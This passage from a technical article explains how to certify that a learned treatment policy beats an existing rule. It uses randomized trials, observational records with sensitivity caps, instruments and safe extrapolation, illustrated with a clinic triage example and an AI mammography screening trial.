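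*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method whose accuracy the planner can set in advance. The method starts with equal weights on a menu of rules. Each round, it finds the state in which the current mixture does worst and cuts each rule's weight according to its loss in that state. After enough rounds, averaging the weights gives a mixture whose worst-case loss is within ε of the smallest any mixture can achieve. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the method needs 2 ln(I)/ε² rounds for a menu of I rules, or about 60,000 for 20 rules and a tolerance of 0.01. Guggenberger and Huang needed far fewer rounds in their examples, but they have no general limit on the number. With both methods, the slow step is finding the worst state.

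### Searching a whole class of policies

Giving every candidate its own group becomes impractical when an algorithm considers thousands of policies. If it is safe, the clinic can randomize the visits themselves, for example by tossing a coin for each caller. It can then evaluate any policy on the same data, because about half the callers will have had the visit the policy would have chosen.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call their version of this approach empirical welfare maximization. Let G be the set of callers to whom a policy gives same-day visits, D a variable equal to 1 for a caller who had such a visit and 0 otherwise, and e(X) the known probability of a same-day visit for a caller with characteristics X. The estimated welfare of the policy is the average over callers of

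- Y × D / e(X), if X is in G;
- Y × (1 − D) / (1 − e(X)), if X is not in G.

If a coin toss assigns the visits, a caller whose visit matches the policy's choice counts twice in the estimate for that policy, and any other caller counts as zero. These estimates are correct on average for every policy, and the method picks the policy with the highest estimate from a chosen class.

The chosen policy can depend on how the analyst codes the outcome. In a finite sample, adding a constant to every outcome changes the estimates of different policies by different amounts, although it should not affect the choice. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore subtract the sample average from every outcome first. This can also make the estimates more precise. In a coin-toss trial of 4,000 callers with the clinic's recovery rates, it would cut the standard error of the estimated gain from about 1.2 points to 0.7.

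Their main theorem limits the average regret of the chosen policy, measured against the best policy in the class:

average regret ≤ C × (M/κ) × √(v/n).

Here C is a universal constant, M is the length of the range of possible outcomes, κ is the smallest probability with which the trial assigns either action, and n is the sample size. The class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, v, measures its complexity. It is the largest number of callers that policies in the class can divide into same-day and routine visits in every possible way. Rules that give same-day visits to callers above some temperature have v = 1, because no such rule can pick the cooler of two callers without also picking the hotter. Rules based on a weighted sum of age and temperature have v = 3. A menu of 20 policies has v of at most 4, since dividing five callers in every way would take 32 policies.

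The proof uses the fact that the chosen policy's estimated welfare is at least as high as that of the truly best policy in the class. Its true welfare can therefore fall short by at most twice the largest estimation error in the class, and that error tends to be larger in a richer class. No other method can improve on the 1/√n rate without further assumptions. For a class with v = 3 and 4,000 callers, the lower bound implies that any method has an average regret of at least about 0.08 points under some possible distribution of the data. Regret can shrink faster if the class contains the best possible policy and few people have treatment effects close to zero, because mistakes are then easier to avoid.

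Some restriction on the class is necessary. Stoye showed in 2009 that when a characteristic such as temperature is continuous and recovery can vary with it arbitrarily sharply, maximum regret against the best unrestricted policy does not shrink to zero as the trial grows. The rules that Manski studied in 2004 avoid this problem because they sort people into a fixed number of groups. But a restriction can exclude much better policies, and the regret in the theorem does not include the loss from missing them. The theorem also limits how much worse the clinic can do than its written rule only if the class contains that rule or one at least as good.

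Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to a US study of job training that randomly offered services to two thirds of applicants. Using data on 11,204 adults, they chose who would be eligible based on years of education and earnings in the previous year. The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months, both with and without subtracting the services' average cost of $774. Gains are per member of the population, compared with offering the services to nobody, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

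| Policy | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | $1,157 (513 to 1,801) | $385 (−259 to 1,028) |
| Best rule with one cut-off for education and one for earnings | $1,277 (519 to 2,034) | $687 (−71 to 1,445) |
| Best rule based on a weighted sum | $1,408 (592 to 2,225) | $712 (−107 to 1,532) |
| Rule based on a linear regression | $1,157 | $466 |
| Rule based on a flexible regression | $1,867 | $1,257 |

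Targeting nearly doubles the estimated gain after cost, but all three intervals in that column include zero. By this standard, the study certifies the programme's effect on earnings but not a gain after cost. The intervals also don't show whether targeting beats making everyone eligible, because they compare each policy with offering nothing. The flexible regression has the highest estimates but no intervals. Its estimates most need correcting, because such a flexible rule can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

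### Certifying the winner

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey (2024) use the term "inference on winners" for the problem of estimating how well a selected policy performs. Their methods adjust the estimate and its confidence interval to account for the selection. The adjustment tends to be small when the winner is far ahead and larger when several policies are close.

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, which they revised in October 2026, build the allowance for selection into the choice itself. Each policy π has an estimated welfare V̂(π) with a standard error s(π), and their method picks the policy with the highest value of

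V̂(π) − k × s(π).

The penalty k is the 95th percentile of the largest standardized error on the menu. With 20 independent estimates, k is 2.80, as in the clinic's trials. In 95% of samples, every policy's true welfare is therefore at least its penalized estimate. Because all the bounds hold at once, the chosen policy's bound holds too, however the clinic used the data to choose it. The reported bound is therefore a P-certificate in Andrews and Chen's sense, without further correction.

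The penalty grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. For independent estimates, it is 3.28 for 100 policies, 3.88 for 1,000 and 5.32 for a million. The sample needed to certify a given estimated gain grows with the square of the penalty. The clinic needs 2.9 times as many callers per group for 20 candidates as for a single policy fixed in advance, and about 10 times as many for a million. Policies that mostly agree have correlated errors and need a smaller penalty. A broad search is therefore practical, but to calculate the penalty the clinic must know every policy the developer searched, not just the winner.

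The menu of policies can also include the status quo. If the clinic already knows the status quo's welfare, the standard error of that value is zero, and the method adopts another policy only if that policy's lower bound is higher. For the best of the 20 candidates, the lower bound on recovery would be 0.73 − 2.80 × 0.0099 = 0.702, just above the written rule's 0.70. This is enough to certify the policy, though narrowly, because the calculation no longer includes the control group's sampling error. Without that change, the policy was not certified. But the result assumes that the old recovery rate applies to the callers in the trial. A mild winter could easily change the rate by 0.2 percentage points, and trials use control groups to account for such differences.

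Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to a budget for US public programmes, using randomized-trial estimates of how many dollars of benefit each programme yields per dollar of net government cost.

| Beneficiaries | Criterion | Allocation | Estimated benefit per dollar (standard error) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | Holistic Wrap-around Services | 1.39 (1.11) | −2.14 |
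| Over 25 | Highest lower bound | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% job training | about 1.17 (0.04) | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | Head Start preschool | 1.84 (0.47) | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower bound | About half Head Start, half Wisconsin Scholars Grant | 1.64 (0.30) | 0.76 |

For adults, the method gives up about 22 cents of estimated benefit per dollar in return for a certificate that the benefits exceed the cost. For younger people, combining two imprecise estimates raises the bound to 0.76, which is still too low to certify that a dollar buys a dollar of benefit. These bounds account only for sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues take each original study's method as given, infer the standard errors from published ranges, and assume that the errors of different programmes are independent.

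No policy can achieve higher welfare than the best one, so a lower bound on the welfare of any policy fixed in advance is also a lower bound on the best attainable welfare. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, show that a slightly inferior policy can give a tighter bound than the best one if the data measure its welfare more precisely. Such a bound can help an organisation decide whether a search for better policies is worth the expense. It does not certify the policy that the search finds, and Ponomarev and Semenova warn that their bounds are generally not valid for the policy selected as best.

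### Leaving uncertain cases to the current rule

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a learned policy abstain where the evidence is weak. The method uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated welfare and others that do nearly as well. Each of the others then abstains wherever it disagrees with the top policy. The method uses the other half of the data to pick the best of these abstaining policies, scoring each abstention as the average outcome of the two actions plus a small bonus. Regret measured with this bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Without the bonus, only the usual 1/√n rate is guaranteed.

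The clinic would apply its written rule wherever the learned policy abstains. If the whole 3-point gain comes from half of the disputed callers, following the written rule for the other half keeps the gain and cuts its standard error from 0.65 to about 0.45 points. But the bonus is relative to a random choice between the two visits, so it does not measure how good the written rule is. The clinic still has to compare the combined policy with that rule.

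Sawarni and colleagues make this comparison on data not used in training. They try several bonuses, combine each resulting policy with the baseline, and adopt the first combination whose lower bound on the gain exceeds zero. With five bonuses and a 5% error limit, each test runs at the 1% level, so the multiplier is 2.33. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method kept wrongful adoptions to 5% or less. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did. With 500 or fewer, testing a single welfare-maximizing policy worked better.

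Testing a policy on a held-out half of the sample makes the standard error √2 times as large, so the margin is 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard errors of the full sample. This is smaller than the simultaneous margin when there are more than five independent candidates. However, the clinic has only the other half of the data for picking its candidate, so it is more likely to pick a poor one.

### What the Swedish mammography trial established

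What a randomized trial can certify depends heavily on the outcome, as a large trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The trial compared a single new procedure with standard practice, so the results need no correction for choosing among policies.

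The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they could. The result certifies a limit on the harm of about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

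The trial does not certify that AI reduces later diagnoses. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction, but the interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quoted Gommers as saying that the study was "not powered to show superiority". If the true rates equal the observed ones, a trial would need about 460,000 women per group, almost nine times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of certifying a reduction at the one-sided 5% level.

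The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups. But both were secondary outcomes, and a correction for testing just these two would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 2.5%, so the difference in sensitivity would no longer be significant.

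A rise in sensitivity is also hard to translate into welfare. Combined with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 262 and 93 without. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% if the number of interval cancers had not fallen at all. Some of the additional cancers may be ones that would have caused illness later if AI had not caught them early. Others might never have caused any, and these results cannot separate the two.

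AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarizes earlier results from the trial, which showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for this gain if it accepts that interval cancers might rise by up to 18%. For a service that counts only interval cancers, the trial gives a favourable estimate but does not certify an improvement.

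## What can records of past decisions certify?

Trials take time and money, but most organisations already have years of records of their own decisions. Those records can help evaluate a new policy only if past practice varied. Suppose staff at the clinic sometimes overrode the written rule. Among the callers for whom the written rule and the learned policy disagree, 30% got the visit the learned policy would have chosen, and 80% of them recovered. The other 70% got the visit the written rule prescribed, and 65% of them recovered.

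The status quo is now the clinic's actual practice, including the overrides. Its recovery rate among the disputed callers is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.695. The clinic can find this rate by counting recoveries, but it can't observe how many of the 70% would have recovered after the other visit.

### If the records contain everything that matters

If the overrides had nothing to do with how callers would recover, the 80% recovery rate would apply to all disputed callers. The gain among them would be 0.80 − 0.695 = 0.105, or 2.1 percentage points averaged over all callers. With 2,000 disputed callers in the records, the standard error is about 0.015, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain among disputed callers is 0.081. Because this bound is above zero, the records certify an improvement under this assumption, provided the clinic did not also use them to choose the policy.

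Staff probably override the rule more often for some kinds of callers than for others, and the usual assumption allows this. It requires only that, among callers with the same recorded characteristics, the type of visit they got was unrelated to their potential outcomes. Econometricians call this unconfoundedness, and hidden confounding violates it. The clinic also needs overlap, meaning that some callers of every kind got each type of visit. The following figures fit the totals above, but the overrides now depend on age.

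| Disputed callers | Share of group | Got the learned policy's visit | Recovered after that visit | Recovered after the rule's visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 50% | 84% | 83% |
| Older | 50% | 10% | 60% | 55% |

If every disputed caller got the visit the learned policy recommends, (0.84 + 0.60)/2 = 72% would recover. The gain is 0.025, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. The 80% was too high because it came mostly from young callers.

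Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to callers whose visit was rare among people like them. A younger caller who got the learned policy's visit counts 1/0.50 = 2 times, and an older one counts 1/0.10 = 10 times. The estimated average over all disputed callers is 0.25 × 0.84 × 2 + 0.05 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.72. The coin-toss trial used the same estimator, but here the clinic has to estimate the probabilities from its records. The estimate is imprecise because over 40% of it comes from older callers who got the learned policy's visit, and they make up only 5% of the disputed group. If staff had never overridden the rule for older callers, there would be no older callers with that visit to weight. A rule applied without any variation causes this problem for every caller.

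A doubly robust estimate adds a model of outcomes and is unbiased if either that model or the model of who gets which visit is right. It starts from the outcome model's predicted recovery rate for every disputed caller and then adds the weighted prediction errors for those who got the learned policy's visit. Suppose the outcome model leaves out age and predicts 80% for everyone. Younger callers do 4 points better than predicted and older ones 20 points worse, so the correction is 0.25 × 2 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 10 × 0.20 = −0.08 and the estimate is again 0.72. Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the clinic wrongly thinks that callers of both ages had a 30% chance of the visit. The prediction errors average zero at each age, so the estimate is still 0.72, whereas weighting alone would give 0.80.

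In *Efficient Policy Learning* (2017; final version 2021), Athey and Wager estimate such a doubly robust score for each person's treatment effect and pick, from a fixed class, the policy that best matches treatment to the scores. In large samples, this policy's regret is at most of order √(v/n), where v again measures the complexity of the class. Kitagawa and Tetenov had reached this rate for known treatment probabilities, but their bound generally shrinks more slowly when an analyst must estimate them. Athey and Wager's result requires unconfoundedness or a suitable substitute. It does not certify a gain over the status quo, because it too measures regret against the best policy in the class.

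### Why records alone cannot certify a gain

Unconfoundedness concerns outcomes that nobody observed, so no amount of data can confirm it. A nurse may override the rule because a caller sounds breathless, which the software may have no field to record. Such unrecorded reasons can bias estimates in either direction. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that a drug looks less effective than it is if doctors give it to the sickest patients, and more effective than it is for patients in general if they give it only to those who benefit most.

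The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone therapy after menopause in both observational data and a randomized trial. In the observational data, coronary heart disease was 40–50% less common among women on the therapy. In the trial, the disease was so much more common among women on the therapy that the investigators stopped the hormone treatment early. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, and the observational data did not record these habits.

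To see what the clinic's records establish without unconfoundedness, let q be the recovery rate that the learned policy's visit would have produced among the 70% who did not get it. Then

gain = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × q − 0.695 = 0.70 × (q − 0.65).

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the gain among disputed callers lies between −0.455 and +0.245. The interval is 0.70 wide because 70% of the outcomes are missing, and more records would not narrow it. Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. If the clinic instead compared the learned policy with the written rule applied without exceptions, it would also not know how the 30% would have done under that rule, and the gain could be anywhere from −0.515 to +0.485.

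No clinic's records can give an interval for the gain that lies entirely above zero. Any records are consistent with a state of nature in which each person's outcome would have been the same under every action, because this assumption fills in only unobserved outcomes. In that state, all policies have the same welfare, so the gain is zero. The worst-case gain over all possible states therefore cannot be positive. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it is usually negative, because people who did well under the status quo might have had an outcome of 0 under the other action. Byambadalai (2022), in *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*, derives the exact bounds for any two policies and notes that they always include zero.

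In the clinic's case, this state requires that the callers whose visits staff changed would have recovered 80% of the time anyway, and the others 65%. A randomized trial can rule out such a state, up to sampling error, but records can do so only under an added assumption.

The formula for the gain also shows how strong the assumption must be. The learned policy does better if q is above 0.65, the breakdown value. Among callers who did get the learned policy's visit, 80% recovered, so the conclusion holds unless hidden differences between the two groups put q at least 15 percentage points below that rate.

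### Capping the influence of hidden factors

A sensitivity model turns this into a calculation by limiting how strongly hidden factors influenced the choice of action. In the statistician Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 version, an analyst picks a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of getting an action by at most Γ. Setting Γ = 1 assumes there is no hidden confounding, and putting no limit on Γ gives the worst-case bounds again.

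A disputed caller had a 30% chance of getting the learned policy's visit, so the odds were 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. With Γ = 1.5, the odds given everything relevant to her recovery could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.64, a chance of between 22% and 39%. By Bayes' rule, the share of callers who would fail to recover after that visit is at most Γ times as high among those who did not get it as among those who did. Since 20% of those who got it failed to recover, q is at least 1 − 0.20Γ for any Γ up to 4.

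| Cap Γ | Lowest possible q | Range of the gain among disputed callers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.035 to 0.152 |
| 1.75 | 0.65 | 0 to 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.035 to 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.175 to 0.198 |
| No cap | 0 | −0.455 to 0.245 |

The learned policy is better in every state if the true cap is below 1.75. The gain would be canceled only if staff had chosen the learned policy's visit for about 35% of the disputed callers who would have recovered after it, and for 20% of those who would have stayed ill. Experienced nurses might well be that good at judging a caller by voice.

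Kallus and Zhou were the first to base a policy-learning method on such a cap. For each candidate policy, their algorithm finds the weights within the cap that minimize its estimated gain over a baseline, then picks the candidate whose worst-case gain is highest. If the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy's estimated worst-case gain cannot be negative, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero. They prove that, if the cap is right, the true gain is, with high probability, at least this estimate minus a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

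The sampling term is too large for practical use. With two actions, outcomes between 0 and 1, a smallest treatment probability of 0.2 and 95% confidence, it exceeds 0.5 even with 10,000 records. A clinic would do better to fix the policy first and then compute the worst case on fresh records with an ordinary standard error. With 2,000 disputed callers and a cap of 1.5, that standard error is about 0.0193, so the lower bound on the gain is 0.035 − 1.645 × 0.0193 = 0.003. The largest cap at which the clinic can certify an improvement is therefore about 1.5, compared with 1.75 if sampling error is ignored.

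### How well do the methods work?

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on simulated data with a true cap of 1.5, where it outperformed methods that assume unconfoundedness. They then learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study of hormone therapy and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an invented bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 units for treated women to represent the therapy's other benefits.

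The results depended on the size of the bonus. When it was between about 0.7 and 1.0, the therapy helped some women and harmed others. Policies learned under unconfoundedness then did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better for moderate caps. With a smaller bonus, the robust method avoided harm but produced no improvement. With a larger one, nearly everyone benefited from treatment, and the standard method did better because the robust method was more conservative. The trial was free of the confounding in the training data, so these results are useful evidence about the method, but they do not show whom to treat because the bonus was invented.

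Kallus and Zhou's calculation requires the weights to have the right average over the whole population, but not among people of each kind. Its worst case can therefore include, for example, a larger share of older callers than the clinic has. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues remove such impossible cases and obtain sharp bounds, the tightest that the data and the cap allow. They also derive doubly robust scores for these bounds, so an analyst can estimate the treatment probabilities with flexible machine-learning models.

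In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive sharp bounds on a policy's welfare and an estimator with the lowest possible variance in large samples. In simulations, they varied the strength of the confounding and gave both robust methods the correct cap. The table shows the average improvement over choosing actions at random.

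| True cap | Inverse-probability weighting | Standard doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With mild confounding, ignoring it worked best. With strong confounding, the standard methods gained almost nothing. Hess and colleagues also used data from a large randomized stroke trial. To create hidden confounding, they deleted some patients based on their blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. With a cap of 24, their method found the best treatment policy of those compared. But they could tell which cap worked best only because they could check against the trial.

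The methods differ partly in what they maximise. Hess and colleagues mainly maximise worst-case welfare, which they describe as equivalent to maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline. Jin and colleagues show that the two can differ under hidden confounding. For example, recovery might be between 55% and 85% after the new action and between 50% and 75% after the old one. The new action has the higher worst-case welfare, but switching to it could lower recovery by 20 percentage points, so a clinic that wants to certify an improvement has to look at the gain.

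Hess and colleagues offer a guarantee against a baseline, but it compares the new policy's worst-case welfare with the baseline's best-case welfare. This includes uncertainty about callers whom both policies treat alike, so even a policy identical to the baseline could appear to do harm. Jin and colleagues' bound depends only on the callers whom the two policies treat differently.

### When the best worst-case policy keeps the baseline

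Jin and colleagues also describe the policy with the highest worst-case gain when any policy is allowed. It depends on the interval of possible average effects of an action for each kind of person. The policy takes the action if the whole interval is above zero, does not take it if the whole interval is below zero, and follows the baseline if the interval contains zero.

The worst-case gain is a sum over kinds of people. Keeping the baseline for one kind adds zero, while switching adds the lowest possible effect of the switch, which is negative whenever the interval of possible effects has zero in its interior. Suppose that under the clinic's chosen cap, the learned policy's visit changes recovery by between +2 and +12 points for disputed callers with a cough, and by between −4 and +9 points for those with a rash. The best worst-case policy switches the first group and keeps the baseline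 for the second, although the second group might benefit from switching too. Without a cap, every interval contains zero and this policy never departs from the baseline.

Hess and colleagues criticise Kallus and Zhou's method for quickly reverting to the baseline as the cap rises. Some of that caution is unnecessary, because the bounds are loose. But even with sharp bounds, a method guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline has to keep it for anyone the evidence suggests switching could harm. Other criteria can favour switching some of these people, but they don't provide that guarantee.

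A baseline can also leave the choice to whoever makes it now. Jin and colleagues consider a planner who may require treatment, forbid it or let people choose as before. The planner requires treatment only where its worst-case effect on people who now go untreated is positive. In the clinic, this condition holds when q exceeds 0.65, since requiring the visit the learned policy recommends would change nothing for the 30% who already got it.

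### How can a clinic defend its cap?

The conclusion depends mostly on the cap placed on how much unrecorded factors can change the odds of treatment. The records cannot be used to determine that cap, so analysts often judge it by comparison with recorded factors. They leave out one recorded characteristic at a time, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly matter more.

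This gives very different answers in different settings. In the hormone therapy data, Kallus and Zhou found that for most characteristics, leaving one out changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2, though age was a notable exception. Jin and colleagues studied 3,826 children who attended the US preschool programme Head Start, another preschool or none. Leaving out family income changed the odds by a factor of up to 3.6, ignoring the most extreme 5% of cases. The factor was 2.6 for the mother's score on an aptitude test and 1.5 for the child's gender. The clinic's conclusion, which breaks down at 1.75, would look safe judged by the hormone therapy data, but five of the twelve characteristics that Jin and colleagues list would be strong enough to overturn it.

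The yardstick is especially doubtful for overrides. The written rule already uses the caller's age, temperature and main symptoms, so a nurse who departs from it is probably reacting to something else. Recorded characteristics may then predict overrides poorly even if unrecorded ones drive them. The clinic could ask staff to note their reason for each override, which would record some of these factors and give a better idea of what remains unrecorded.

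Kallus and Zhou also suggest checking how a policy designed for one cap would perform if the true cap were higher. In the hormone therapy data, a policy designed for a cap of 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true cap was 1.1 to 1.2. A policy designed for 1.14 was safe for true caps up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was weaker. This check shows the effect of assuming the wrong cap, but ruling out a higher true cap, such as 1.5, still requires a separate argument.

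### What instruments and monotonicity add

Additional assumptions, such as having an instrument, can narrow the interval without a cap. An instrument affects which action people get but is otherwise unrelated to their potential outcomes. If the phone system assigns callers to nurses at random and some nurses override the rule more often than others, the nurse can serve as an instrument. Each nurse's records give bounds on how all disputed callers would do after the learned policy's visit. Because the nurses have similar callers, all these bounds must hold at once.

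Suppose two nurses each take half the calls. The first chose the learned policy's visit for 50% of disputed callers, of whom 78% recovered, and the second chose it for 10%, of whom 90% recovered. Overall, 30% of disputed callers again had that visit, and 80% of them recovered. The first nurse's records imply that between 39% and 89% of disputed callers would recover if all had that visit. The second nurse's records imply a wider range, 9% to 99%, so they add nothing. The gain, previously between −0.455 and +0.245, is now between −0.305 and +0.195, a narrower range that still includes zero.

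An instrument can certify a gain if it changes almost everyone's action. Suppose a third nurse had chosen the learned policy's visit for 90% of her disputed callers, and 80% of the callers given that visit had recovered. Then at least 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of all disputed callers would recover after that visit. If the clinic's overall recovery rate among disputed callers were still 69.5%, the certified gain would be 2.5 percentage points. The argument fails if the nurse also gives better advice over the phone, because her callers would then recover more often whatever visit they got.

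Researchers with an instrument often estimate the average effect on compliers instead, meaning the people whose action changes with the instrument. In the clinic, these are the callers who get a visit from some nurses but not others. Manski objects that this effect is not relevant to policy and that researchers study it because they can estimate it credibly. Jin and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which new people are compliers. A large benefit for callers on whom the nurses would disagree does not certify a policy that also changes visits for callers on whom they would all agree.

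Instruments can also help set a cap. In the US job-training study that Kitagawa and Tetenov used, about 23% of people did not follow their random assignment, so hidden factors influenced who took part. Jin and colleagues raised the cap until, for 80% of people, their lower bounds on the effect of training were as cautious as those from the random assignment. This gave a cap of 2.5. But even at a cap of 1.5, the policy with the highest worst-case gain, compared with training nobody, trained almost no one. Under unconfoundedness, the same method recommended training nearly everyone.

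Monotonicity assumptions restrict the direction of an effect. If a same-day visit never harms anyone, a policy that only moves callers from routine to same-day visits cannot lower recovery. This assumption alone gives a lower bound of zero on the policy's effect, because same-day visits might help nobody. It also assumes away infections caught in a crowded waiting room, which could make such a policy harmful.

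Byambadalai shows that a second monotonicity assumption can raise the bound above zero. Suppose that healthier callers would recover at least as often as frailer ones after either kind of visit, but in the records 66% of the healthier callers and 70% of the frailer ones recovered. If same-day visits never do harm, at least 70% of the frailer callers would recover after a same-day visit, and so would at least 70% of the healthier ones. At most 66% of the healthier callers would recover after a routine visit, and so would at most 66% of the frailer ones. The average effect of a same-day visit is then at least 4 percentage points in both groups, even though nobody knows why some callers got a same-day visit and others did not.

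## Can a new policy be certified when the existing rule never varied?

The clinic's records were informative about the learned policy only because staff sometimes overrode the written rule. Many organisations apply a rule without exceptions, such as an income limit for food assistance or a formula that ranks patients waiting for a liver. Suppose the clinic's software has done the same. Every disputed caller got the visit the written rule prescribed, and 65% of them recovered. If m is the share who would have recovered after the learned policy's visit, then

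gain = 0.20 × (m − 0.65).

Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall gain lies between −0.13 and +0.07.

The records lack overlap, because no disputed caller got the visit that the learned policy would assign. Inverse-probability weighting fails because there is nobody to weight. A doubly robust estimate just repeats the outcome model's prediction, because there are no prediction errors to correct it with. Hidden confounding is not the problem, since the software used only recorded characteristics. Capping the influence of hidden factors does not help either, because the odds of a visit are zero and multiplying them leaves them at zero.

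The clinic can only extrapolate. Suppose a model fitted to other callers predicts m = 0.80, which implies a gain of 3 percentage points. If the prediction is off by at most λ, the gain is at least 0.20 × (0.15 − λ), so the clinic can certify the policy only if λ is below 0.15. The clinic cannot use held-out records to check whether λ is that small.

If the clinic can vary its rule even slightly, it does not need the model. Suppose it picks 200 of the next 2,000 disputed callers at random and gives them the visit the learned policy recommends. If 80% of them recover, compared with 65% of the other 1,800, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference is 10 percentage points, or 2 points averaged over all callers. But even a small experiment is sometimes unethical or impractical.

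### Safe policy learning

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, propose a method for this situation. It restricts the forms that the outcome model can take, where the outcome model gives the average outcome for each kind of case after each action. Suppose the clinic's rule gives same-day visits to callers with a temperature of at least 39.0°C, and the clinic is considering a lower threshold. The clinic might assume that the recovery rate after a same-day visit changes by at most 10 percentage points per degree.

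The clinic next finds every model that satisfies the restriction and fits the records. If 80% of callers at 39.0°C recovered after a same-day visit, the rate at 38.5°C must be between 75% and 85%. 72% of callers at 38.5°C recovered after a routine visit, so a same-day visit would raise their recovery rate by 3 to 13 points. The table gives this range for three temperatures, and again for each if the clinic allows the recovery rate to change by up to 20 points per degree.

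| Temperature | Recovered after a routine visit | Effect of a same-day visit, at most 10 points per degree | Effect of a same-day visit, at most 20 points per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8°C | 70% | +8 to +12 | +6 to +14 |
| 38.5°C | 72% | +3 to +13 | −2 to +18 |
| 38.2°C | 74% | −2 to +14 | −10 to +22 |

For each candidate policy, the method then finds the lowest gain across all the remaining models, and picks the policy whose lowest gain is highest. If callers have only the temperatures in the table and the limit is 10 points per degree, the chosen policy lowers the threshold to 38.5°C. Going down to 38.2°C would add callers whose recovery might fall by 2 points. The existing threshold of 39.0°C is also a candidate, so the method keeps it when every change could do harm.

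With limited data, the method replaces each observed rate with a confidence interval and keeps every model that passes through all the intervals. This makes a change harder to justify. If the clinic has 400 callers at 39.0°C and 400 at 38.5°C, the 95% lower bound on the worst-case effect is −2.0 points, even if it tests only the change at 38.5°C. With 4,000 callers at each temperature, the bound rises to +1.4 points.

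### What the guarantee depends on

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the chosen policy is at least as good as the existing rule if the true outcome model satisfies the restriction and the existing rule is among the candidates. Policies are compared by the policy-maker's measure of welfare, which other people affected may not share.

With finite data, their theorem allows the new policy to be somewhat worse than the existing rule, by an amount that depends on the sample size n and the complexity of the policy class. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α − δ, where α is the chance that the confidence intervals fail and δ is a second error rate that the analyst chooses. For two actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the part of the allowance that does not depend on complexity is 12 × √(ln(1/δ)/n). With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this part alone is 21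 percentage points, more than the clinic can tolerate. A bound for a single change fixed in advance, as in the temperature example, is much more useful.

How far the clinic can lower the threshold depends largely on the limit it assumes. If it allows recovery rates to change by up to 20 points per degree, it can lower the threshold only to 38.8°C, and with no limit it has to keep 39.0°C. The records can show that a limit is too low, if recovery rates at neighbouring temperatures differ by more than it allows, but they cannot show that it is high enough at temperatures where nobody got a same-day visit.

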